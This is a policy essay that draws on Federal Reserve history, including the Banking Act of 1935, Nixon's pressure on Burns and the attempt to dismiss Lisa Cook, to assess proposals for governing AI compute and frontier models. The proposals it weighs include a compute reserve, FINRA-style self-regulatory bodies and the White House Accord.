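Binder and Spindel say that the system's inability to coordinate was a key contributor to the onset of the Depression. This is hard to accept in full, because the Depression began in 1929 and Richardson and colleagues find that the voluntary arrangement of 1930 appeared to work well until the summer of 1932. The 1932 breakdown could only have prolonged or deepened the slump, though earlier disputes may have done more damage than Richardson and colleagues suggest.

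A unified central bank might also have chosen badly. Many bankers and economists of the time believed in the real bills doctrine, which held that the money supply should follow the volume of short-term business loans. Businesses borrow less in a depression, so following the doctrine would shrink the money supply just when the economy needed more money. A single board that believed this could have made the same mistake in every district.

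Separate Reserve Banks could make different choices. Binder and Spindel cite research by Gary Richardson and William Troost, who used the border between two districts as a natural experiment and found that monetary intervention reduced banking panics. This comparison is informative only if the Reserve Banks on either side acted differently. Michael Bordo and Edward Prescott defend decentralisation more broadly, arguing that the Reserve Banks have been an important way for new ideas to enter the system.

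Decentralisation let the Reserve Banks experiment with new ideas, which can take years to change policy. But a banking crisis can require a decision within days, and in 1933 nobody made the Reserve Banks act together. That failure alone gave Congress a strong reason to change the system, regardless of how much it contributed to the Depression.

### How the Banking Act of 1935 moved power to Washington

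Congress first tried to solve this in 1933 by creating a Federal Open Market Committee made up of the heads of the twelve Reserve Banks. Richardson and colleagues describe the committee's decisions as binding, while Richardson and Wilcox write that a Reserve Bank could decline to take part but could not trade against the committee. The Board could veto the committee's decisions but had no votes on it.

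Marriner Eccles, who became head of the Board in November 1934, wanted Washington to have much more power. He thought over a hundred people shared responsibility for monetary policy, so none of them felt it keenly. His amended bill gave the Board control of securities trading, discount rates and reserve requirements. It also let the President replace any Board member at any time. Eccles reasoned that an administration has to deal with the country's economic problems and cannot do so without influence over money. The House passed the bill mostly as he wanted it.

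In the Senate, the bill went to a subcommittee led by Glass. Of the sixty witnesses, most who took a position favoured centralising decisions, but almost all opposed putting the President in control. Adolph Miller, a Board member since 1914, complained that the original structure made it hard to find the "responsible agent". He feared both "political control" and "banker control". Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, a confidant of President Franklin Roosevelt, proposed nationalising the Reserve Banks to create a monetary agency as independent as the Supreme Court. Unlike Hamilton, who had thought that political independence required private control, Morgenthau thought the government could own the whole system and still leave it independent.

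The hearings also revealed that Congress had deleted the words "for cause" from the law in 1933, which weakened Board members' protection from removal. Almost no one had realised this, including Glass, who said, "I must have been asleep." Eccles told his critics that legal protection hardly mattered, because no qualified governor would stay once the President wanted someone else. Lisa Cook has since proved him wrong by going to court to keep her seat.

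The final law followed the Senate's version. It restored the for-cause rule and took the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller off the Board. All members of the renamed Board of Governors took the title of governor, and the heads of the Reserve Banks became presidents.

| | Under the 1913 Act | Under the 1935 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | Chairs the Board | Has no seat |
| Presidential appointees | Five, plus two officials who sit by virtue of their jobs | Seven, with fourteen-year terms |
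| Securities trading | Each Reserve Bank decides for itself | One committee decides for all, with seven governors and five Reserve Bank presidents |
| Discount rate | Each Reserve Bank sets it, and the Board's power to change it is in dispute | Each Reserve Bank must submit its rate to the Board every fourteen days |
| Head of a Reserve Bank | Directors choose | Directors choose, and the Board must approve |

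Congress changed the committee again in 1942, introducing the current voting arrangement. Richardson and Wilcox (2025), in *How Congress Designed the Federal Reserve to Be Independent of Presidential Control*, argue that the 1935 Act is the main source of the Federal Reserve's independence in monetary policy. The conventional account instead credits a 1951 agreement with the Treasury. Their evidence about Congress's intent is strong, because Congress considered a bill for presidential control and replaced it.

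The new law did not immediately make the Federal Reserve act independently. Long terms and protection from dismissal allow officials to resist a President, but the officials must also want to. Eccles stayed on as chair until 1948 and faithfully carried out Roosevelt's monetary programme because he still believed this was his job.

### Which version is "the Fed model"?

The legal historian Peter Conti-Brown (2016) warns against treating the debates of 1913 as the founding of today's Federal Reserve. He argues that they explain how Congress wrote one statute and deserve no more weight than the institution's other founding moments. In 1935 Time magazine predicted that the Reserve Banks would go from "members of a league" to "subjects of the Reserve Board". The law Congress finally passed did shift power toward the Board, but by less than Time predicted, because Reserve Bank presidents kept votes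 on the Federal Open Market Committee.

The directors that member banks elect no longer control a bank that can set its own monetary policy. This change is easy to miss because member banks still hold stock and vote much as they did in 1913.

Anyone who proposes "a Fed for compute" therefore needs to say which version they mean. If Congress copied the 1913 Act, AI companies would elect most of the board members of several regional bodies. Each body would allocate chips and could refuse to act with the others in an emergency. A Cabinet secretary would chair the national board above them. If Congress copied the 1935 Act instead, a public board whose members serve long terms would hold most of the votes on a single national policy. The Cabinet would have no seat, and the companies would have only indirect influence, through a minority of the voters.

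A company that cites the Federal Reserve to justify letting industry allocate computing power is describing something closer to the 1913 version, which Congress replaced after twenty-two years. If it also cites the Federal Reserve's later record of independence, that record comes from a system in which bankers had much less power.

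## Which AI proposals resemble the Federal Reserve?

No published proposal appears to copy the whole Federal Reserve for AI, but looser comparisons have circulated for years. Marketplace's radio item *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023) raised the idea of governing AI through something like a central bank. The appeal was that central banks around the world tend to see a financial crisis in similar ways and draw on shared expertise when they respond. This argument supports expert coordination and would apply equally to a central bank with no private stockholders.

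Each of the more detailed plans resembles the Federal Reserve in part. Plans to manage the supply of chips resemble it in what they would do, but they don't specify who would be in charge. Other plans, modelled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers, resemble it in mixing industry and public members, but they would govern the release of finished models, not allocate chips. The table also covers arrangements that are less like the Federal Reserve but already exist or have attracted the President's interest.

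| Proposal or programme | What it controls | Who owns or pays for it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reserve | The flow of new advanced chips to the market | One government or several | Government authorities, chosen in a way nobody has specified |
| Strategic compute | A dedicated supply for the government's own use | The government | The government |
| Hassabis's standards body | Safety tests before a model's release | AI companies | Independent technical experts under federal supervision |
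| Bessent's regulator | Safety reviews of top models | AI companies | An independent body that answers to a federal agency |
| AI SRO with a two-sided board | Rules for developing and releasing frontier models | A charge on compute providers | Governors elected by developers, and a larger number of independent governors |
| Government equity stakes | Shares in AI companies | The companies' shareholders, including the government | Company boards |
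| White House Accord | Each company's own safety controls | Each company | Each company, in talks with a White House task force |
| Public research computing | Time on publicly funded machines | Governments, with some company donations | Public bodies |

### A reserve that buys chips

Sastry and colleagues develop the compute reserve from a simpler idea, a legal limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. This quota would slow the growth of computing power, but it would also raise prices and discourage investment in factories that take years to build. The government's only way to influence who got the chips would be to let high prices drive some buyers out.

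Under a compute reserve, a government or group of governments would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips from the leading manufacturers at fair market value. In the United States, the Defense Department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move its orders for standard products to the front of the queue. Manufacturers would still sell what they made, so their factories would stay busy and they would still have a reason to expand. The reserve could also speed up supply later.

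The reserve's officials would then review the evidence regularly, perhaps every six months, to judge how well efforts to reduce risk had worked since the last review and decide how much new computing power to release. In the paper's main example, they conclude that AI is advancing somewhat too quickly for society to adapt. They fill half of every order from the previous six months, and the reserve buys the other half and keeps it for at least six more months. In another example, the officials are comfortable with current levels of computing power but worried about the next generation. They might publish targets for safety and social resilience that developers and governments should meet before the next review.

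The reserve could release chips by reselling them or renting out time on them, as a cloud company does. It could refuse to supply large quantities to buyers it had not vetted. The chips it held back could still earn money through work such as graphics rendering, less risky AI projects or a joint international research programme. The reserve would need a way to monitor that work, because a customer who rented chips to render films might use them to train a model.

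The reserve would not take chips away from anyone who already had them, or stop developers from improving their algorithms and data. It would slow progress but not reverse it. Because existing chips would be untouched, an equal percentage cut in orders would favour established companies, even if no official intended it. Suppose a large developer with a million chips orders 100,000 more, and a newcomer with none orders 10,000. If the reserve fills half of each order, the large developer has 1.05 million chips instead of 1.1 million, a loss of about 5 percent. The newcomer has 5,000 instead of 10,000, a loss of half. Developers that expected a cut might also order twice what they needed, and officials would then have to judge which orders were genuine.

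Sastry and colleagues compare the compute reserve with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (the government's emergency stock of oil), the oil producers' cartel OPEC, and central banks, and take these as signs that a compute reserve is feasible. In a footnote, they add that the designers of modern independent central banks try to keep them as free as possible from partisan and private commercial interests. This makes the comparison an awkward precedent for sharing control with industry. Sastry and colleagues admire central banks partly for keeping commercial interests out, and they neither propose seats for AI companies nor offer an argument for giving frontier developers votes on a compute reserve.

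Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. A reserve might give too much power to its member governments or to the few people who ran it. It would need a lot of money to start. Its purchases would probably make chips more expensive, although such a large buyer might be able to bargain prices down if the law allowed. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the reserve could waste much of its spending unless it found enough work for them. Societies rarely trust officials with the power to set the pace of a whole technical field, and Sastry and colleagues leave open whether doing so here would be wise. The nineteen authors disagreed about which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, were desirable.

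A reserve that belonged to one country would also have trouble slowing AI if developers elsewhere carried on. The proposed answer is to invite several countries to run it together and make membership the main or only way to get advanced chips. That could attract countries, but it would make exclusion a severe penalty. Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards for all controls on compute but do not design any for the reserve. One possible model is the notice and hearing a bank gets before the Federal Reserve's governors suspend its access to loans.

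### Government computing and government shares

OpenAI has also compared computing power with oil, but in support of a different plan. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the four party leaders in Congress on May 26 about "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical operators that would let the government run frontier models whenever it needed to. He argued that the government has to secure computing power before it knows exactly what it will use it for, because new models appear every few months and new data centres take much longer.

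Lehane's example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the machine was already there, researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model on it for national security work once the model became available. Lehane called this an exception and said the government had underinvested in similar capacity. He cited the Strategic Petroleum Reserve as an instructive precedent, though he acknowledged differences.

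Both plans involve a public stock of chips, but their purposes are nearly opposite. A compute reserve would hold chips back from the market when officials thought AI was moving too fast. Strategic compute would help the government use frontier models sooner. Under that plan, private companies could still buy whatever chips they could afford, so no one would allocate the whole supply. Lehane asked for the government to control the computing power and did not ask for a vote on its use. OpenAI would still benefit, since it supplies the government with models that need such hardware.

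Governments in the United States and Europe already hand out computing time on a smaller scale. The US National AI Research Resource began in 2024 as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation. According to Sastry and colleagues, one of its goals is to narrow the gap between AI companies and everyone else, including universities and startups. Researchers apply for time, and the foundation and its partners review the applications. Companies contribute chips, cloud credits and access to models, but the programme has no board whose members they elect. EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union and participating countries, also holds competitions for time on its supercomputers. The European Commission and the participating countries have votes on its governing board, while industry has an advisory role.

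These programmes allocate compute, and they work without industry votes. They are weak evidence about a body that controlled most of the supply, though, because their unsuccessful applicants can still buy chips or rent them from a cloud company. Such a body would face far more pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake.

Another idea is for the government to buy equity stakes in major AI companies, which President Trump has expressed interest in discussing with AI leaders. This would reverse the Federal Reserve's arrangement, in which private banks hold stock in institutions that do public work. It is closer to the First and Second Banks of the United States, in which the government was a minority shareholder.

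Those banks show that ownership does not guarantee control, and a modern stake could be just as passive. When the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no board seat. Shares in a frontier developer would let taxpayers benefit from its profits, but they would give the government influence over who gets compute only if they came with votes or special rights. They would also give the government a financial reason to favour the companies it partly owned, which would be a serious problem if it were also dividing chips between those companies and their rivals.

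### A stockbrokers' regulator as the model

The plans that come closest to shared control are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for their customers or themselves. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Bodies like FINRA are called self-regulatory organizations (SROs). Firms must join and fund them, and the supervising agency can direct or veto their actions. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

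A self-regulatory organization like FINRA would give industry a more direct role than the Federal Reserve does, because its members elect people who vote on the rules. The Federal Reserve's member banks have no vote on the rules they must follow. Comparing such an organization to the Federal Reserve therefore understates how much power AI companies would gain, although the need for government approval would limit that power.

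Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026. Many of its prospective members already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. The Forum has no legal authority or government supervisor, and membership is voluntary.

In June, Google published a framework that adopts the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a standards body funded by industry and supervised by the federal government. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three AI policy specialists, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive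 capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved effective, companies would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States.

Days later, a Bloomberg report, reprinted by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said the administration was considering a similar plan for an independent regulator with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. A Chinese account of the same news by 杨, *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, adds that both financial and technology companies would help set the safety standards. It also says Hassabis wanted industry to supply both money and computing power for the tests. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI praised his plan, as did Musk, even though all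 three compete with Google.

Support from rivals might mean that the plan treats them fairly, or that the largest companies expect to do well under rules they help to write. The government has not acted on the plan. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order calling for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO), but the order stalled.

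### A board that needs both sides' consent

Thomas has published the most detailed design. Any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join, a threshold only a handful of models on the market exceed. This threshold measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, so he expects a capability test to replace it eventually. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or hold board seats.

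Thomas says the composition of the board may be the most consequential choice. He would have member developers elect the industry governors together rather than give each company a seat, because a governor who needs votes from several companies has less reason to push rules that help only one, though each founding company might get its own seat for a transitional period. Independent governors, with no material business ties to the industry, would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. FINRA itself has twelve public governors and ten from industry.

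A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. A candidate would need the votes of both a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The winner would take the seat unless the supervising agency vetoed the choice. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Since the first independent governors would have no predecessors to vote for them, Congress would either name them in the law or set up a special committee to select them.

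The double vote resembles the choice of a Reserve Bank's president, which neither the bank-elected directors nor the governors' appointees can make alone. If Thomas's board had nine independent governors and six from industry, a candidate would need at least five votes from the first group and four from the second, so three industry governors could block any candidate. This should keep out people whom either side considers hostile or incompetent, but it may also favour candidates who have never upset the industry.

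Vacancies could also erase the independent majority. If three independent governors left that hypothetical board and industry governors blocked every replacement, the board would be tied 6–6. Thomas does not say whether governors would stay on until successors took over, as members of the Federal Reserve's Board do when their terms expire. That rule would not fill a seat after a resignation or death. A statute could let the supervisor make a temporary appointment after a few months of deadlock, which would give both sides a reason to compromise.

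Thomas's board differs most from the Federal Reserve in that elected officials would appoint none of its members after the first round of appointments. He regards this as a strength because the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* allowed the President to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Since no agency is safe from political control, he relies on the private board for independence and on the supervisor for political accountability.

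The supervisor would have to approve each of the SRO's rules before it took effect, as a constitutional limit on private rule-making also requires. It could ask the SRO for a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. It could also punish developers directly, hear appeals and penalise the SRO for failing to enforce its rules. Thomas would give this job to an agency built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. He argues that the SEC knows how to supervise an SRO but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge how well a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

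The SRO would fund itself by charging companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate. This fee is the only direct connection between Thomas's plan and compute. It would make computing power slightly more expensive for everyone but would not determine who got it.

### Objections from the history of finance

Critics of the FINRA model have also drawn mostly on finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, published by the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organization might have a narrow role but objects to making it the whole system. He worries that Congress could lock in an arrangement that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

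FINRA's history lends some support to this objection. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, once had more freedom from the SEC. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, experience showed that self-regulation fell short of what regulation required. Congress responded in 1975 by subjecting more of self-regulatory organizations' rules and disciplinary actions to federal approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change those rules, issue its own and enforce the law directly. Congress left the private body in place but moved authority to the government, much as it had moved authority from the Reserve Banks to Washington in 1935.

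Thomas can reply that his design incorporates the lessons of 1975, since his supervisor could approve and replace rules from the first day, and enforce them itself. That is a good answer to the charge that he would leave AI companies to police themselves, but a supervisor can have strong powers and rarely use them. Thomas himself observes that the SEC seldom edits SRO rules.

The independent majority may also be fragile. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), FINRA, which Thomas uses as his example of a public majority, has asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. The public majority dates from a 1996 SEC enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. Congress could guard against such a reversal in AI by fixing the balance of seats in law, as it did with the three classes of Reserve Bank directors in 1913, so that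 an SRO and a sympathetic supervisor could not change it on their own.

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy are friendlier to the idea, calling a FINRA-inspired body a potentially reasonable answer to a coordination problem. They worry more about unresolved details, starting with funding, and compare companies that pay for their own evaluations with the banks and other issuers that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. They also warn that a public majority on the board may not be enough because the interests of its public members can shift over time.

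They propose splitting the work into three parts with separate funding. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but their money should not influence the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Thomas's charge on compute providers would spread the cost and weaken any single developer's leverage, but it would break this rule by paying the staff who drafted the standards. Some providers, including Google, also develop frontier models. The Reserve Banks have less of this problem because they cover their expenses from their own earnings rather than depending on contributions from the banks they supervise.

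The other concerns are harder to compare with anything in finance:

- **Secrecy.** An AI evaluator would produce findings that were themselves sensitive, and its access to unreleased models would make it a major target for spies. Thomas would bar foreign companies from membership, which does nothing to stop hackers.
- **Access.** Companies now decide which models outsiders may test, under confidentiality agreements. Thomas has a convincing answer here, since his SRO could examine every member's models, including those that only its own employees use.
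- **Talent.** Few people outside the companies can test frontier models well. Thomas would pay engineers about $1 million a year and borrow others from member companies. The borrowed staff would bring current knowledge, but they might also expect to return to the employers whose rules they had helped to draft.
- **Measurement.** There is no settled science of how to assess these models, and a certificate can become outdated when a model changes. No arrangement of board seats solves that.
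- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Google's long-term answer is for each country to test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. The public may also distrust a body that tests for cyberattacks and bioweapons but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

Others object to the government's role. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that any federal supervisor would answer to the President, who could dismiss its leaders at will. He applies this argument to Treasury's plan, under which he says the new body would report to a Treasury official. According to Thomas, who follows Bloomberg, it would report to the SEC instead.

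Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the model of international accounting standards. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write the standards, and for 25 years it was what he calls a club. The SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

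This goes further than Thomas in removing industry from the decisions and in limiting the government. It might work for defining a good safety audit, where the standard can apply equally to every company, but it is a poor model for allocating chips. A board that decided which companies could grow would need someone who could overrule it or replace its members after a bad decision, and a veto over new appointments would come too late.

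Supporters of an SRO place more weight on speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the plan by arguing that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rule-making. A year earlier, the newspaper had run an article condemning SROs as unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong in government. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a normal agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but argues that it has never done this for a direct regulator and has done it repeatedly for SROs. That supports using an SRO to write technical rules quickly, but it does not show that industry members should vote on how many chips their competitors receive.

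### The White House Accord

The administration has adopted something much looser than an SRO. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," signed by six AI companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), and staff with enough authority to act on the findings. They also promised outside audits and a board committee to review progress.

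The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and continued to oppose federal legislation. That opposition is also an obstacle to Thomas's full plan, which needs a law to make membership compulsory and its rules binding. As a first step, Thomas suggests the President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version exempt from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met standards it had approved.

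The original commitments had no dates until the companies met the White House task force in December. According to Stan, the officials there included the task force's three vice chairs and the director of the White House science office. Industry and government were therefore negotiating directly, but they did not share a board or vote on anything.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the Accord as a path toward a self-regulatory standard but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The timetable already shows one gap, because each company is to hire its auditor by the end of December but has until the end of January to put its own minimum standards in place. Gadinis had asked what standard California's new AI auditors were supposed to inspect against, and the same problem applies here. Without a common standard,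 six auditors could approve six different sets of controls, and the public could not tell which company had chosen the least demanding standards for itself.

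## What keeps politicians from controlling the Federal Reserve?

Thomas gives private members a large role on his AI board partly to protect it from the President. The Federal Reserve seems to support this strategy, since bankers help choose some of its leaders and the President has unusually little control over it. But it also has long terms, its own income and other protections that have little to do with bankers. If those protections account for most of its independence, a body that allocates computing power could copy them without giving AI companies any seats.

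Presidents always have a reason to push the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates. EconoFact's *How Immune Is the Federal Reserve From Political Pressure?* (2025) explains that lower rates stimulate the economy in the short run, which is especially tempting before an election, but risk inflation later.

### Which protections need private members?

| Protection | How it limits politicians | Could a wholly public body have it? |
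|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms and for-cause removal | A President inherits most of the governors and cannot dismiss them at will | Yes, if the courts allow it |
| Its own income | Congress cannot cut the budget to punish a decision | Yes, if it has something to charge for |
| Reserve Bank presidents | The White House does not choose five of the twelve voters | Yes, if someone else chose them |
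| Support from banks and investors | They may object or demand higher interest rates | Mostly |
| Custom | Presidents and officials hold back from using all their legal powers | Yes, but a new body would start with none |

Fourteen-year terms protect the Board only if governors stay. Irwin points out that in recent decades governors have tended to leave early, especially after serving as chair or vice chair. Each early departure gives the President another seat to fill.

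The Reserve Banks earn most of their income from interest on government debt and other securities, which they buy with money they create. When interest rates rose in 2022 and the Reserve Banks began paying out more than they earned, they set the losses against future profits and kept operating without money from Congress. The member banks' stock contributed almost nothing to their ability to do this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a purely public body, also funds itself by charging the banks it supervises. But it is part of the Treasury, and its income does not make it independent of the President.

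Private membership is most likely to matter in the choice of Reserve Bank presidents, because member banks elect half of the directors who choose them. But the White House is limited because someone else makes the choice, and that could be another public official. Katz and Miran warned in 2024 that if a President dismissed the whole Board, the Supreme Court might well side with him and give him control of the FOMC. Their plan to let state governors choose the Reserve Banks' directors was partly a defence against this. The Bank of England has set interest rates independently since 1997, though the British government has owned all of it since 1946.

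Banks and bondholders lose money when unexpected inflation reduces the real value of what borrowers owe them, so they have reason to object if a President forces interest rates down. A bank would have that reason even if it owned no Reserve Bank stock. Membership may make bankers more loyal to the Federal Reserve, but that loyalty is hard to distinguish from their interest in being repaid in money that has kept its value.

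### What happened when Nixon pressed the chair

President Richard Nixon thought tight monetary policy had contributed to his defeat in the 1960 election, and he wanted looser policy before he ran again in 1972. In 1970 he made his friend and adviser Arthur Burns chair of the Federal Reserve. Burns wrote in his diary in 1971 that he had received "a stern letter from the President" urging him to expand the money supply. At the time, the governors already had fourteen-year terms and could be removed only for cause, and Reserve Bank presidents had five votes.

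Drechsel (2026) used this episode to estimate how political pressure affects the economy in *Political Pressure on the Fed*. He searched the daily schedules of Presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Federal Reserve officials. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6, although the law on the Federal Reserve's independence was much the same under both. Custom and personality probably explain part of the difference. The troubled economy of the 1970s may also explain part of it, because it gave Presidents more reason to consult the chair.

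A President may call the chair in a recession just to ask for advice, so the number of contacts does not measure pressure. Drechsel built a statistical model that predicts each quarter's contacts, interest rates, prices and other economic figures from earlier quarters. He treated departures from these predictions as political pressure if contacts and prices were higher than predicted and interest rates were lower. He also required the model to attribute the jump in contacts in late 1971 mainly to pressure, because the historical evidence for it is strongest then. Nixon met Burns 17 times in each of the last two quarters of that year.

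In the model, enough pressure to produce ten extra contacts in a quarter immediately lowers interest rates by one percentage point and, after several years, leaves prices about 4 percent higher than they would have been. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over a decade, which adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to inflation each year. Drechsel found little sign that output rises and no change in unemployment, so the President does not get the stronger economy he wanted.

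The definition partly determines the result, because a surprise counts as pressure only if prices rise at first. The model is therefore useful mainly for estimating how large the increase becomes and how long it lasts. The international system of fixed exchange rates also broke down in 1971, which could have raised prices by itself. To check this, Drechsel left out the contacts and looked for a general inflationary shock in that year, and the resulting price increase was short-lived. His results were similar when he added President Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s.

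Historians disagree about how much Nixon changed Burns's mind. Drechsel concedes that the diary contains no "smoking gun". Robert Hetzel, who wrote before the diary was published, acknowledged Nixon's pressure but argued that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power. If so, Burns might have favoured easy money even without that pressure.

Members of Burns's own committee openly opposed him. Between February 1970 and the 1972 election, FOMC members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy than the committee adopted. From the election until Nixon resigned in 1974, 12 of the 17 dissents were for easier policy. Members with secure jobs were willing to object before the election, but they were outvoted. Drechsel's totals do not separate governors from Reserve Bank presidents, so they cannot show whether dividing the committee's seats between the two groups led to the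 objections.

The chair accounted for 92 percent of the contacts Drechsel found. Only 22 were with Reserve Bank presidents, 16 of them with the president of the New York bank. The White House may have found other Fed officials hard to influence, or may have thought winning over the chair was enough. The Nixon episode fits the second explanation better, because Burns could bring a majority with him.

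Drechsel also offers some evidence that political pressure raises expected inflation by much more than an ordinary cut in interest rates does, probably because people can see the pressure happening. This gives investors a reason to demand higher rates, which could protect the Federal Reserve by discouraging a President from applying pressure. But the effect comes after a fairly long delay, and a President with an election in a few months may not worry about it.

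### How Reserve Bank presidents vote

Selecting Reserve Bank presidents separately protects the Federal Reserve only if they sometimes vote against the chair. In *Regional Dissent*, Bobrov, Kamdar and Ulate (2024) examined their votes at the FOMC's 224 scheduled meetings from 1990 to 2017. The New York president never dissented. The others dissented in 89 of their 896 votes, or about one in ten. Most of these dissents opposed the looser policy that U.S. Presidents usually want, with 72 for tighter policy and 17 for looser.

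Bobrov and colleagues then tested whether conditions in a president's district affected these votes. They scored a dissent for looser policy as 1, a dissent for tighter policy as −1 and agreement with the chair as 0. They compared presidents voting at the same meeting, who all faced the same national economy. When unemployment in a president's district was one percentage point higher, the president's votes shifted toward looser policy by about 9.2 percentage points, a figure that combines more dissents for looser policy with fewer for tighter policy. The drop in dissents for tighter policy is probably a large part of this, since dissents for looser policy were so rare.

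The chair's style also seems to matter. Under Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve until 2006 and discouraged open dissent, the estimate was only 5.6 points and could have been due to chance. After he left, it rose to about 13.3 points. Earlier work by Geoffrey Tootell, covering 1965 to 1985, found little or no regional effect. Reserve Bank presidents can thus use the same legal independence very differently over the decades.

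*Regional economic conditions and monetary policy* (Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea, 2008) found similar evidence in transcripts of FOMC meetings. Regional conditions affected the preferences of Reserve Bank presidents. The paper found weaker evidence of the same effect among governors, and national conditions mattered more than regional ones for both groups.

These studies show that the presidents bring something different to the committee, but not that private membership is the reason. Bobrov and colleagues leave open whether presidents favour their home districts or know them best and assume that the rest of the country is similar. Presidents chosen by state officials could do either. Every Reserve Bank has directors elected by member banks, so researchers have no comparison group of presidents chosen without them. Congress took bankers out of the choice in 2010, and the regional effect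 was stronger in the years after Greenspan, which include that change. This hints that the effect does not depend on bankers' votes, although the study does not compare the years before and after 2010.

Regional voting also gives some people more influence than others. The San Francisco district has less than a third of the voting share its population would justify, so high unemployment there may influence the Fed's decisions less than high unemployment in a smaller district.

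### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

On August 25, 2025, President Donald Trump told Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, that he was removing her. No President had ever fired a governor. Trump accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Board. William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had made the accusation in a letter to the Attorney General. Cook denied it, and prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026 (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and Cook's seat could have given his appointees a majority of the Board.

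Cook sued, and on September 9 a district court ordered that she could stay in office while the case continued. An appeals court refused to suspend the order six days later. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court also refused, by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the for-cause rule and found that Cook had not received proper notice or a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether the accusation was a good enough reason to dismiss her.

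The for-cause rule held only because the courts kept Cook in her seat during the lawsuit. The government had argued that she should wait until the end of the case for any remedy, which would probably have been back pay. Back pay would have compensated Cook, but the President could meanwhile have tried to fill her seat and change the Board's majority.

The ruling also left the President a way to try again to fire Cook. Trump promised in a post the same day to "take appropriate action immediately", according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*. By August he had begun a formal for-cause process. Only one earlier President, William Howard Taft, had completed such a process, more than a century ago, according to *To fire Cook from the Fed, Trump looks to channel Taft* (Campbell, 2026).

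On October 9 the White House set up a committee of inquiry and told Cook to attend a hearing on November 5, as PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. The committee's three members were Trump's top economic adviser, Kevin Hassett; his choice for Labor Secretary, Keith Sonderling; and Andrea Lucas, whom he had appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cook's lawyers replied that she would be at official meetings in Europe that day. The White House moved the hearing to December, and in November she declined to attend that one too.

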